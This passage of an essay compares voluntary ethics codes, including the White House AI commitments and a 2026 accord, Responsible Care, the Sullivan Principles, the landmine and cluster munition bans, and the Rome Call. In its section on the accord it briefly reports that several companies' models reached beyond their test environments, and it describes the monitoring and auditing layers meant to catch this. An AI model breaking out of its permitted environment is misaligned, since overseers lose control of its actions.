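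*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording, and scored all 16 companies on them. The commitment on research into societal risks, for instance, became four indicators, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. A company earned that point if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

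Wang and colleagues used only documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding press reports and leaks. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Vague commitments were a main cause of the disagreements.

The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, did worst with 13 percent. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The average for this area was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

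The rubric measures what companies disclose, so these figures don't show that the companies kept half their promises. They had promised disclosure only in the commitment on public reporting, and a company might guard its weights closely and have good reason not to say how. Other scores are too generous. The highest average, 92 percent, was for watermarking and related ways of marking AI-made content, partly because companies that make no audio or images got those points automatically. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, even though the encryption on its platform prevents it from detecting some abuse.

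The larger problem in judging whether the pledge had an effect is that there is no baseline. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies before July 2023, or any company that never signed. Their automated searches went back to the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn points for something it did six months before it promised to do it.

Some of the results look like what Downs and colleagues would predict. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which Wang and colleagues put down to market forces, since listing a model's abilities also advertises it. None earned the point for supporting efforts to help citizens understand the technology, which does not help sell their products. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 42.5 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices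 suited the commitments better. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, partly to show whether anything had changed.

### Responsible Care and the Global Compact

Studies of older industries have the baselines and comparison groups that are missing for AI. The best-studied code is Responsible Care, which the main American chemical trade association adopted in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent over the 1980s. Polls showed that people who didn't live near a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careless firms damaged the reputation of careful ones.

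King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes a code that was much more detailed than the Rome Call. It had ten guiding principles and more than a hundred management practices in six sets, and each of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt it. But companies set their own targets. The rule on pollution required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without any figure, and a company could meet it by using less office paper. Each year the members assessed themselves and sent in results signed by the chief executive, which nobody outside had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

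King and Lenox wanted to know whether an industry code could work without sanctions. Some scholars thought it could, because executives who meet regularly can shame laggards, new values can take root in a company, and firms can copy each other's best methods. Others expected heavily polluting firms to join for cover and members to do as little as possible. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) treats these two problems, which economists call adverse selection and moral hazard, as the standard risks of such codes.

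Since 1987 American law has required large plants to report their toxic emissions to a public register, which gave King and Lenox figures for both members and non-members from before the code began. They found that the firms that joined tended to be among the dirtier ones in their lines of business. After the code began, members improved no faster than non-members, and if anything more slowly. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, using a longer run of data, estimated that members' plants released about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by other firms.

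This is strong evidence against unchecked codes, but the same two economists also estimated that members' plants had about two-thirds fewer accidents than they would have had without the code. The likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and kills its own workers, so managers are glad to learn how other firms prevent one, whereas pollution falls mostly on the neighbours. If that is right, a voluntary code for AI might do real good where companies share an interest, such as keeping thieves away from their model weights, but very little for people like a job applicant whom an algorithm has unfairly rejected.

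The association later tightened its code. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative, Terry Yosie, responded to the research by saying that the old codes had been replaced by a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King has since written, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited the study with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. King thinks codes work when campaigners or the threat of regulation put pressure on members, somebody impartial checks compliance, and members have a forum for revising the rules. The American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body had these advantages. King and Lenox note that it twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

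The United Nations Global Compact is closer to the Rome Call. Kofi Annan, then secretary-general, launched it in 2000. Companies join by committing to ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and they must publish a progress report every year. The UN has removed thousands of companies for failing to report, but it does not verify what the reports contain.

In *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2015), Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash compared the human rights and environmental records of UN Global Compact members and non-members among nearly 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members did worse than non-members on costly, fundamental measures and improved only on more superficial ones. Berliner and Prakash concluded that companies were enjoying the goodwill of membership without making the costly changes. Part of the gap may come from who joins, since companies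 with poor reputations have the most to gain from association with the UN. Either way, an annual report that nobody verifies was not enough to hold members to their pledge.

### The Sullivan Principles

The strongest counterexample is a code that Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister who led a large church in Philadelphia, wrote for American companies in South Africa. Sullivan joined the board of General Motors in 1971 and urged it to leave the country, where the apartheid laws separated people by race and denied the Black majority a vote. The company refused. In 1977 Sullivan announced his code for companies that stayed, and twelve signed it, including IBM, which signed the Rome Call in 2020.

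The six original principles mostly covered things an outsider could check. Companies were to end segregation in canteens, toilets and workplaces, give equal pay for equal work, and train and promote Black employees into skilled and managerial jobs. They were also to improve workers' housing, schooling and health care. In apartheid South Africa these were deep commitments in Downs and colleagues' sense, because they went against both law and custom. Sullivan kept raising the standard, and by the mid-1980s signatories also had to respect Black workers' right to organise and had to press publicly for the repeal of apartheid laws.

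Sullivan had no legal power over anyone, so he relied on grades. Each year the consulting firm Arthur D. Little collected information from the companies and published a report naming those making good progress, those making some progress and those that needed to do more. Universities, pension funds and city governments used the grades to decide whose shares to hold or whose products to buy, so a bad grade could cost a company money. Churches and students were already campaigning for investors to sell their shares in any company that did business in South Africa, which gave executives a strong reason to want a good grade.

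Well over a hundred companies signed. They reported that they had largely desegregated their workplaces and adopted equal pay for equal work, and they spent heavily on schools and housing. It is uncertain how much of this the code caused. The grades depended a good deal on the companies' own reports, and Black trade unions were forcing changes on employers that had not signed. Still, taking down the segregation signs in a canteen is a specific change, and it is hard to see why so many American firms would have made it at the same time without the code and the campaign around it.

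Even so, much of the anti-apartheid movement disliked the code. American companies employed only about one percent of the country's workers, and critics thought that good grades under the code gave those companies a respectable reason to stay and pay taxes to the government. Sullivan came to accept much of this criticism, an early form of the ethics-washing argument. In 1985 he gave South Africa two years to dismantle apartheid. When the deadline passed in 1987, the main apartheid laws were still in force, Nelson Mandela was still in prison and Black South Africans could not vote in national elections. Sullivan announced that the code had failed to end apartheid, and called on American companies to leave South Africa and on the United States to cut off trade.

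The code worked best on what companies controlled, their own workplaces, in large part because of the grading. It could do little to change a government that had never signed it. A convener for AI could expect a similar limit. Published grades might change how a company tests its models, but they would not determine government policy on autonomous weapons.

### The White House accord of September 2026

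The newest voluntary commitment by AI companies has some of the checks that earlier ones lacked. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor should check it too, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

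The accord had no deadlines at first. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed with the White House on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the board committee's first review by then.

This is an advance on 2023, when the White House could not monitor whether companies kept their word, and it is far ahead of the Rome Call. By New Year anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. But a company can meet the deadline just by signing a contract. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may start work a month before there are any minimum standards to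 audit against. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the dated commitments obliges the company to publish the findings. This helps directors check on managers, which is useful, but Arthur D. Little's grades let everybody check.

The accord also lacks the outside pressure that King thinks effective codes need. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump, who opposes federal legislation on AI, praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president presented the approach at the launch as working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The usual charge of ethics washing therefore needs adjusting, because the companies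 had little need to head off a federal law that the president did not want and Congress could not agree on. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start".

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the commitment a positive step in many ways, with questions still open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

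The selection argument also applies to the accord. OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024, so promising to have one changes little for OpenAI. It probably changes more for Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. The rule that models must not break into other systems may require more change, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments. But those incidents were embarrassing enough that the companies would surely have tightened their controls anyway, so a fall in such incidents next year will not show that the accord caused it.

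Publishing the audits would help most. Campaigners had already objected to secrecy in a separate scheme, a voluntary framework for the government to review the most advanced models in confidence. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release that framework. Investors would also have a reason to read the audits. Duball mentions that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. Shareholders could use an AI company's audit as pension funds used Sullivan's grades, provided that the company lets them see it.

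## The view that moral institutions succeed by campaigning for a legal ban

After ten years of trying to improve how American companies behaved in South Africa, Leon Sullivan asked his government to cut off trade. Another view of moral institutions, close to his final position, holds that churches, charities and campaign groups achieve most when they ask states to ban something by law and keep asking until enough states agree. The best evidence comes from the treaties on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. Governments had talked for years about restricting both weapons, with little result. In each case, one government then called for a ban, and states signed a treaty 14 months later for landmines and just over two years later for cluster munitions.

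### The campaign against landmines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when anyone steps on it or touches it, even long after a war has ended. In the late 1980s, surgeons from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, began treating growing numbers of civilians with mine injuries. The ICRC estimated that mines were killing or wounding about 24,000 people a year. A 1980 United Nations convention on conventional weapons restricted how armies could use mines but did not ban them.

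In October 1992 six organisations issued a joint call for a complete ban on landmines. RFK Human Rights' *Protection from Landmines and Non Violence* lists them as Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. None was religious. Their work included treating the injured, clearing fields and documenting abuses, and mines had made much of it harder. They became the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which wanted states to stop using, making, stockpiling and exporting mines. Valcárcel Silvela (2024), in *Unorthodox and Historic*, counts more than 350 supporting organisations within two years of the first appeals in 1991.

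The ICRC joined them in February 1994. It normally takes its complaints to governments in private, but its president, Cornelio Sommaruga, called publicly for a total ban. Surgeons' testimony had "scandalized" him, according to the ICRC's profile *Cornelio Sommaruga*. In November 1995 the ICRC followed with advertisements in print and on television and radio. According to Maresca and Maslen's *The Banning of Anti-Personnel Landmines*, newspapers and broadcasters donated space worth more than three million dollars, with a potential audience of over 700 million people. The aim, according to ICRC (1995), was to "stigmatize" mines in the eyes of the world before governments resumed their review of the 1980 convention. Stigma here means disapproval strong enough to damage the reputation of anyone who uses or makes something, even if they never promised to stop. Archbishop Desmond Tutu and the Dalai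 Lama, both Nobel Peace Prize winners, added their names to the appeal.

Governments were slow to support a ban. Sommaruga pressed the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, for a total ban on mines, without success. The Independent quoted a Foreign Office spokesman as saying that mines could "play a legitimate defensive role", and Sommaruga complained that people kept telling him a ban was "utopian".

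The review of the 1980 convention worked by consensus, so any military power could block a ban. It ended in May 1996 with tighter rules on mines, although more than 40 states already wanted to prohibit them. Canada then offered to host the states that favoured a ban, to plan what to do next. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, closed that meeting in Ottawa on 5 October by inviting every government to come back before the end of 1997 and sign a treaty (Maslen and Herby 1998, *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*). The governments there had not expected this. Only about 50 governments worldwide had publicly supported a ban, and nobody could be sure the plan would work. Sommaruga, the ICBL and the UN secretary-general backed the plan at once.

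A core group of ten states (Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland) then ran the process outside the United Nations. Austria wrote the drafts and circulated them for comment. At a conference in Brussels in June 1997, 97 of the 156 states attending signed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban. Only states that supported the declaration could vote at the final negotiations in Oslo in September, where a two-thirds majority would decide if delegates could not reach consensus. These rules meant that a government had to accept the treaty's purpose before it could negotiate the wording, and that a few reluctant states could not block the rest.

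At Oslo, the United States asked for exceptions for the Korean peninsula and for anti-personnel mines contained in mixed weapons systems. The other delegations refused both. Another state proposed letting governments use mines for their national security under "exceptional circumstances", but the rest rejected this too because they thought it would undermine the whole treaty. The delegations adopted the text on 18 September, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December. Two more had signed by the following April, bringing the total to the 124 that Finnemore and Sikkink give. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

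The campaign had also benefited from unforeseen publicity. Diana, Princess of Wales, had visited mine victims in Angola early that year, and she died the day before the Oslo conference opened. Maslen and Herby count the media attention that followed among the reasons for its success.

### Jesuits, monks and two million signatures

Religious bodies joined the landmine campaign early but did not start it. The Jesuit Refugee Service (JRS), a Catholic organisation that works with displaced people, has the best-documented role among them. Denise Coghlan, an Australian Sister of Mercy, began working for JRS in 1988 in the camps on the Thai-Cambodian border, one of the most heavily mined places in the world. JRS later opened a vocational training centre in Cambodia for people with disabilities. Many of the trainees were former soldiers from the four sides of the civil war, and some had laid the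 mines that crippled their fellow trainees. Coghlan came to think that mercy towards the injured wasn't enough, and that justice required her to campaign against landmines.

In 1994 she went to a JRS meeting in Rome, where Peter-Hans Kolvenbach, the head of the Jesuits, committed the order to the campaign. According to the interview *Cambodia* (Jesuit Refugee Service, 2011), JRS decided to help survivors tell their own stories, ask Jesuit universities to work on the ethics, join national campaigns instead of setting up its own global one, and look after the needs and rights of people injured by mines.

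The Cambodian campaign began with a letter from four of the former soldiers, one from each faction, begging the world to stop making and laying mines and to clear those already in the ground. Coghlan noticed that they hadn't asked for anything for survivors like themselves. JRS used the letter to launch a petition that gathered more than two million signatures. One of the four, Tun Channareth, who had lost both legs, asked Pope John Paul II to support the ban, and he did. When the ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize, Channareth received it in Oslo for the campaign.

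Buddhist monks in Cambodia also became heavily involved, together with the Coalition for Peace and Reconciliation, a local peace group. In Ireland, the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi helped run the national campaign.

Much of this history comes from JRS itself, which is likely to be generous about its own part. For example, JRS describes itself as a founding member of the ICBL, but it was not among the six organisations that founded the campaign in 1992. It did help to found the Cambodian campaign, and a profile by the treaty's own support office, the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit (2011), calls Coghlan a pioneer. The campaign would probably have got its treaty without the churches, since its founders were secular and the ICRC had far more reach. JRS brought people who were harder to find elsewhere. A defence ministry can dispute a casualty estimate much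 more easily than it can argue with a man who has laid mines, lost his legs to one and forgiven the other side.

### The Oslo Process on cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens and scatters up to hundreds of bomblets. Those that fail to explode lie on the ground like mines. Israeli forces used cluster munitions on a large scale in southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006. When the members of the 1980 convention met that November, the UN secretary-general urged them to deal with the weapon, but they agreed only to hold more expert talks. On the last day, Norway announced that it would start negotiations outside the convention.

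Norway and its partners closely followed the landmine precedent, as the steps described in the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012) show.

| Step | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the 1980 convention ends without a ban | May 1996 | November 2006 |
| One government proposes a separate treaty | Canada, October 1996 | Norway, November 2006 |
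| States endorse the aim, as a condition of taking part in the final talks | 97 in Brussels, June 1997 | 82 in Wellington, February 2008 |
| States adopt the text | Oslo, September 1997 | Dublin, May 2008 |
| States sign | 122 in Ottawa, December 1997 | 94 in Oslo, December 2008 |
| Treaty enters into force | March 1999 | August 2010 |

The process also had a deadline from the beginning, because 46 states promised in Oslo in February 2007 to finish by the end of 2008.

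The hardest argument was about which weapons to ban. Borrie (2008), in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, describes a loose group of "like-minded" countries, mostly allies of the United States. France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain were especially active in it. These countries wanted to keep some newer types, and they worried about fighting alongside an American army that still used the weapon. The promise of February 2007 suited them because it covered only cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", and a government could say that its own did not. But the draft for the Vienna conference that December omitted the phrase. It banned all cluster munitions and left three blank spaces for exceptions, so any government that wanted one would have to argue for it.

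One candidate was the M85, an Israeli-made bomblet, some versions of which self-destruct if they fail to explode on impact. Norway's defence research institute, the charity Norwegian People's Aid and a British bomb disposal expert compared test data with what they found in Lebanon, where roughly one in ten of the self-destructing type had failed, far more than tests had suggested. By the end of the conference, delegates had filled two of the three spaces with harmless munitions such as smoke and flares, leaving only one for anything explosive.

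The allies still won some concessions in the final treaty, which exempts weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet is heavy, aims at a single target and can disable itself. It also lets members take part in military operations with states that have not joined, a provision campaigners criticised sharply. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed out of the process.

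Church groups were concerned about cluster munitions well before Norway was. The Mennonite Central Committee, the relief agency of North American Mennonite churches, had worked since the 1970s in Laos, where bomblets left by American air raids kept killing farmers. It published early reports on the weapon. In 2003 the Dutch branch of Pax Christi hosted the meeting in The Hague where campaigners launched the Cluster Munition Coalition.

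The Holy See had a role that no other religious body could have had, as a member of the core group that wrote the drafts and ran the conferences, alongside Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Holy See*, it played a leading role throughout and sought the strongest possible treaty. It ratified the treaty on the day it signed, to send what its foreign minister called "a powerful political signal" in a speech reported by Vatican Information Service (2008). Since then it has argued for strict readings of the text, under which members should not invest in companies that make cluster munitions and joint operations don't suspend anybody's obligations. Vatican City has made using the weapon in war a crime with a minimum sentence of twenty years.

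The Holy See has never owned cluster munitions, so it gave up nothing by supporting the ban. Religious work in a country also did not always determine what its government did. Cambodia, where Coghlan and the survivors had worked for years, helped lead the campaign for the treaty but then didn't sign it.

### How scholars explain the bans

The political scientist Richard Price wrote the best-known account of the landmine campaign, *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). Price argues that the campaigners first turned mines from a military matter into a humanitarian one, by collecting and publicising figures on the injured that no defence ministry had an interest in collecting. They then attached the new norm to older ones. Armies already accepted that they must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and most states had accepted that some weapons, such as poison gas, are unacceptable. If a mine cannot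 make that distinction, someone who accepts the old rules has a reason to accept the new one. The stigma grew as campaigners showed that mines belonged in a category people already despised, without having to invent a new morality.

Price also describes a shift in the burden of proof. Usually a weapon stays legal until its critics show that its harm outweighs its military value, and the people who know most about that value want to keep the weapon. The campaigners instead got governments to defend mines in public. In 1996 the ICRC published a study by a retired British brigadier, who reviewed 26 conflicts and found none in which anti-personnel mines did much to determine the outcome. A government that wanted to keep them now had to produce a counterexample. The blank spaces in the Vienna draft shifted the burden in the same way for cluster munitions. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie 2009), a longer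 history of the cluster munitions treaty, has a chapter on the shift.

Campaigners now describe reversing the burden of proof as a standard technique. Duck of Minerva's *Reversing the Burden of Proof* (2012) points out that they use it in one campaign at a time and do not propose it as a general rule for new weapons. Each new campaign therefore has to win the same argument again.

It is hard to learn from successful campaigns alone, because other weapons may have been just as suitable for a ban and had no campaign. Carpenter (2011) argues in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* that at least as many comparable weapons have escaped attention as have attracted it. She attributes this to a few very well-connected organisations that act as gatekeepers. Hundreds of smaller groups follow when Human Rights Watch or the ICRC takes up a cause, but even a dedicated campaigner with good evidence gets little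 hearing when they pass it over. Her neglected cases in 2011 included depleted uranium ammunition and autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch took up autonomous weapons the next year, and a global campaign began in 2013. Carpenter wrote in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* that the campaign opposed weapons that did not yet exist, while depleted uranium, which people said was already harming thousands, still lacked comparable attention.

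Carpenter's argument fits the role of religious bodies. JRS knew about mine injuries in 1988, and the Mennonites knew about bomblets in Laos before that, but neither could put the weapon it knew about on the world's agenda alone. Both became influential in coalitions where better-connected organisations had taken up the cause. A pope can get a hearing for almost anything, but he speaks on many subjects, and getting a hearing isn't the same as having staff who follow one weapon for years and brief diplomats on definitions.

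Another doubt is whether a ban means much if the strongest military powers refuse to join. In *Norms Without the Great Powers*, Adam Bower notes that prominent theories of international relations treat those powers as the most important in making and enforcing rules. He argues that a treaty can still have influence without them, because it is a social practice as well as a contract and changes what other states expect. Birdsall's review of the book, which has the same title, summarises his finding on mines. States outside the mine treaty could not simply ignore it, as realists would have expected them to, and had to engage with expectations that they officially rejected. Some tried to avoid the treaty, though, by favouring other legal rules that only narrow the conditions under which armies may use mines. Bower finds the same pressure much weaker for the International Criminal Court.

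Bower's later article *Entrapping Gulliver* describes how this worked on the United States. American officials had agreed over the years that mines did terrible harm to civilians, and campaigners kept pointing to the gap between those statements and US policy until the Obama administration announced in 2014 that it would follow almost all of the ban.

Rutherford (1999), in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*, compares the landmine ban with the 1899 bans on poison gas and on dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body. Those bans were also adopted by majority vote without the support of many major powers. Most armies gave up dum-dum bullets, but both sides used gas in the First World War. The norms that the campaigners built can also weaken. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, 2026) reports wide use of both mines and cluster munitions in recent conflicts,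 including in Ukraine.

### What the Rome Call does not have

Both campaigns asked governments for something they could clearly do or refuse to do. The Rome Call instead asks its signatories to support six principles, most of which no company would admit to rejecting. Axworthy's invitation also set a date, December 1997, so a foreign minister who was still undecided then would be conspicuously absent from Ottawa. The Rome Call is open for signature indefinitely, so potential signatories have no deadline for deciding.

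The two kinds of text also came out of very different arguments. Under the older UN rules, an anti-personnel mine was one "primarily" designed to be set off by a person, so a government could say that its mine was primarily for something else. The ICRC and the ICBL pressed to remove the word, more and more states agreed, and Austria took it out of its second draft. The Rome Call has similar qualifications, such as the requirement that AI be explainable "in principle". There is no sign that anyone disputed those two words, probably because no company stood to lose a product over them.

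The landmine treaty was weak on verification. At a meeting in Bonn in April 1997, some states insisted on detailed verification while others thought a clear rule mattered more. The ICRC wanted as much verification as possible but urged governments not to let the question delay the ban, since states had largely obeyed earlier weapons bans that had no verification. The treaty ended up relying mainly on governments' annual reports on themselves, an approach close to the one that failed in Responsible Care and the Global Compact. The campaigners in the ICBL therefore set up the Landmine Monitor, whose researchers report every year on how well countries are keeping to the treaty. Valcárcel Silvela calls it the treaty's de facto monitoring mechanism. The sponsors of the Rome Call could start monitoring their signatories in the same way now, without anyone's permission.

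Pope Francis, under whom the Academy launched the Call, also admired the model of campaigning for a legal ban. In *Laudate Deum*, a 2023 letter on climate change, he cited the Ottawa process as an example of how civil society can create "effective dynamics that the United Nations cannot".

### Did states lead and campaigners follow?

A sceptic can argue that governments led the way to both bans. Canada issued the invitation, Austria wrote the drafts, and Norway hosted the final landmine talks and later began the process on cluster munitions. Campaigners attended the 1997 Oslo conference as observers, without a vote. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty* attributes the result first to Canada's leadership and second to its cooperation with the ICBL. The leading governments also had good reasons of their own to act. Championing a popular cause brought them prestige, and European armies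 had less need of minefields after the Cold War.

The order of events counts against this. The Cold War had been over for several years when Sommaruga went to see Hurd, and Britain still refused to consider a ban, yet it signed one in 1997. The demand for a total ban came from outside government, when officials regarded it as unrealistic, and campaigners had been building support for it for four years by the time Axworthy spoke. Canada could invite governments to Ottawa, but it had no means of pressing dozens of undecided ones through their own newspapers and voters in the 14 months available. The campaign did, because it had members in those countries. It also had a seat at the drafting meetings.

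The talks under the 1980 convention give some idea of what governments do when they keep control of the process. They produced tighter rules on mines in 1996 and a promise in 2007 to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions, but the cluster munitions talks broke down without agreement in 2011. The contrast with the two ban treaties is striking because many of the same states negotiated those too. But the older forum gave campaigners less influence and also gave every military power a veto. The ban treaties might therefore owe as much to majority voting as to moral pressure, and the two effects are hard to separate.

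The sceptic is still partly right. In the spring of 1996 the campaign had the support of the public, the ICRC and more than 40 governments, but it had no prospect of a treaty until one government was willing to proceed without the agreement of the others. Most religious bodies can only try to persuade such a government. The Holy See can act as a government itself, and it did so in the Oslo Process, where it had the same standing in the core group as Norway despite having no weapons of its own to bargain with.

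## Did the companies that signed the Rome Call act differently afterwards?

The companies that signed the Rome Call made less definite promises than the states that gave up countable stockpiles under the weapons treaties. But each company signed on a known date, so its conduct before and after can be compared. Much of what the companies have done since is consistent with the Call, and a few decisions ran against it. There is very little evidence that the Call caused any of this, partly because the companies had adopted most of its principles before they signed.

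### The principles the companies already had

Microsoft first drafted its AI principles in 2016 and formally adopted them in 2018, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). In 2018, IBM published its Principles for Trust and Transparency, which state that AI should augment human intelligence, that data and insights belong to their creator, and that technology must be transparent and explainable. Later that year, IBM published a guide for its designers that covered accountability, fairness, explainability, respect for users' values, and users' rights over their data.

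| Rome Call, 2020 | Microsoft, 2018 | IBM's two documents, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency | Transparent and explainable technology |
| Inclusion | Inclusiveness | No heading |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Accountability |
| Impartiality | Fairness | Fairness |
| Reliability | Reliability and safety | No heading |
| Security and privacy | Privacy and security | Ownership of data, users' data rights |

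Judging by the headings, IBM slightly overstated its case when it said its own principles already proposed all six. The headings don't mention reliability, but IBM was already working on it, having released free software in April 2018 for testing how well AI models withstand attack. Inclusion is the only principle that IBM might plausibly have adopted from the Call. The hope in the Call's introduction that technology will support people and not replace them is also close to IBM's principle about augmenting human intelligence.

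So Microsoft cannot have learned these principles from the Vatican, and some influence may have run the other way. Benanti and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, met at the Vatican in 2019 while developing the Call, according to McClenahan, who reported on a later meeting between them for the Catholic agency OSV News. By then Microsoft had already had its six principles for a year.

This doesn't prove that Microsoft supplied the list, since similar ones were common. *AI and Ethics*, an analysis by the research director of the interfaith group AI and Faith, compares the Call with statements from more than 30 other organisations and finds that its principles match many of them, some earlier and some later. It also sorts the statements into over 40 kinds of principle, many of which the Call leaves out, including redress. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI had asked for accessible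 ways to put things right when a system harms someone unjustly. The drafters of the Call could have borrowed that too, and it would have given Microsoft and IBM something new to do.

### Facial recognition in June 2020

Facial recognition is the only technology the Call singles out for new regulation. A little over three months after the signing, both companies announced limits on it in the same week. At first, this looks like the best evidence that the Call changed what they did.

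IBM acted first, on 8 June 2020, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress that the company had stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition. *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reprints the letter. Two days later Amazon, which had not signed the Call, announced a one-year pause on sales of the technology to police. On 11 June Smith said that Microsoft would not sell it to American police departments until a national law "grounded in human rights" governed it.

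The reasons the companies gave had little to do with Rome. A police officer in Minneapolis had killed George Floyd on 25 May, and protests had spread across the United States. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* reports that Krishna's letter named Floyd and two other Black Americans whose deaths had caused outrage, Ahmaud Arbery and Breonna Taylor, and offered to work with Congress on police reform. Christopher Padilla, an IBM vice president, then urged Congress to pass a policing bill named after Floyd. Global Voices' *Black Lives Matter forces an IBM U-turn on facial recognition* (2020) attributes the decision to pressure from activists. Krishna used IBM's own 2018 principles as the standard when he listed the uses of facial recognition that the company would not condone.

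The decision probably didn't cost IBM much either. CNBC reported at the time, citing an unnamed source, that the business brought in little revenue, and IBM continued to support existing clients.

Microsoft's pledge changed even less. The company was not supplying facial recognition to any American police department when Smith made the promise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Smith attributed this to "the principles that we've put place", as quoted in Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police*, and noted that the pledge was in keeping with past policy. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* (2020) dates the company's campaign for a federal law to 2018. Washington, Microsoft's home state, passed a law on government use of the technology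 in March 2020, a month after the signing. Microsoft welcomed the law, but Smith had already been lobbying for such rules for two years.

Research on error rates had also put pressure on both companies. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. IBM's was wrong for about 35 percent of darker-skinned women and Microsoft's for about 21 percent, while both were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji retested the companies, IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 17 percent and Microsoft's to under 2 percent. Amazon, which the first study had not covered, got about 31 percent wrong. This is much better evidence of influence than anything connected with the Rome Call, because it includes measurements before and after and, for comparison, a company that nobody had yet named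 in public. The studies also worked much as Sullivan's grades did in South Africa.

Companies that had not signed the Call behaved at least as cautiously. Google had declined since December 2018 to sell a general-purpose facial recognition service, and Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. The June 2020 announcements were consistent with the Call, but they provide almost no evidence that it caused them.

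### IBM's contract with the Home Office

Three years later IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government for a national biometrics platform. According to Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, IBM would first match fingerprints, then add facial recognition for immigration, and finally provide face matching for the police. Officials would be able to compare one photograph with a database of faces. In September 2020 IBM had described this "one-to-many" matching as the type of facial recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

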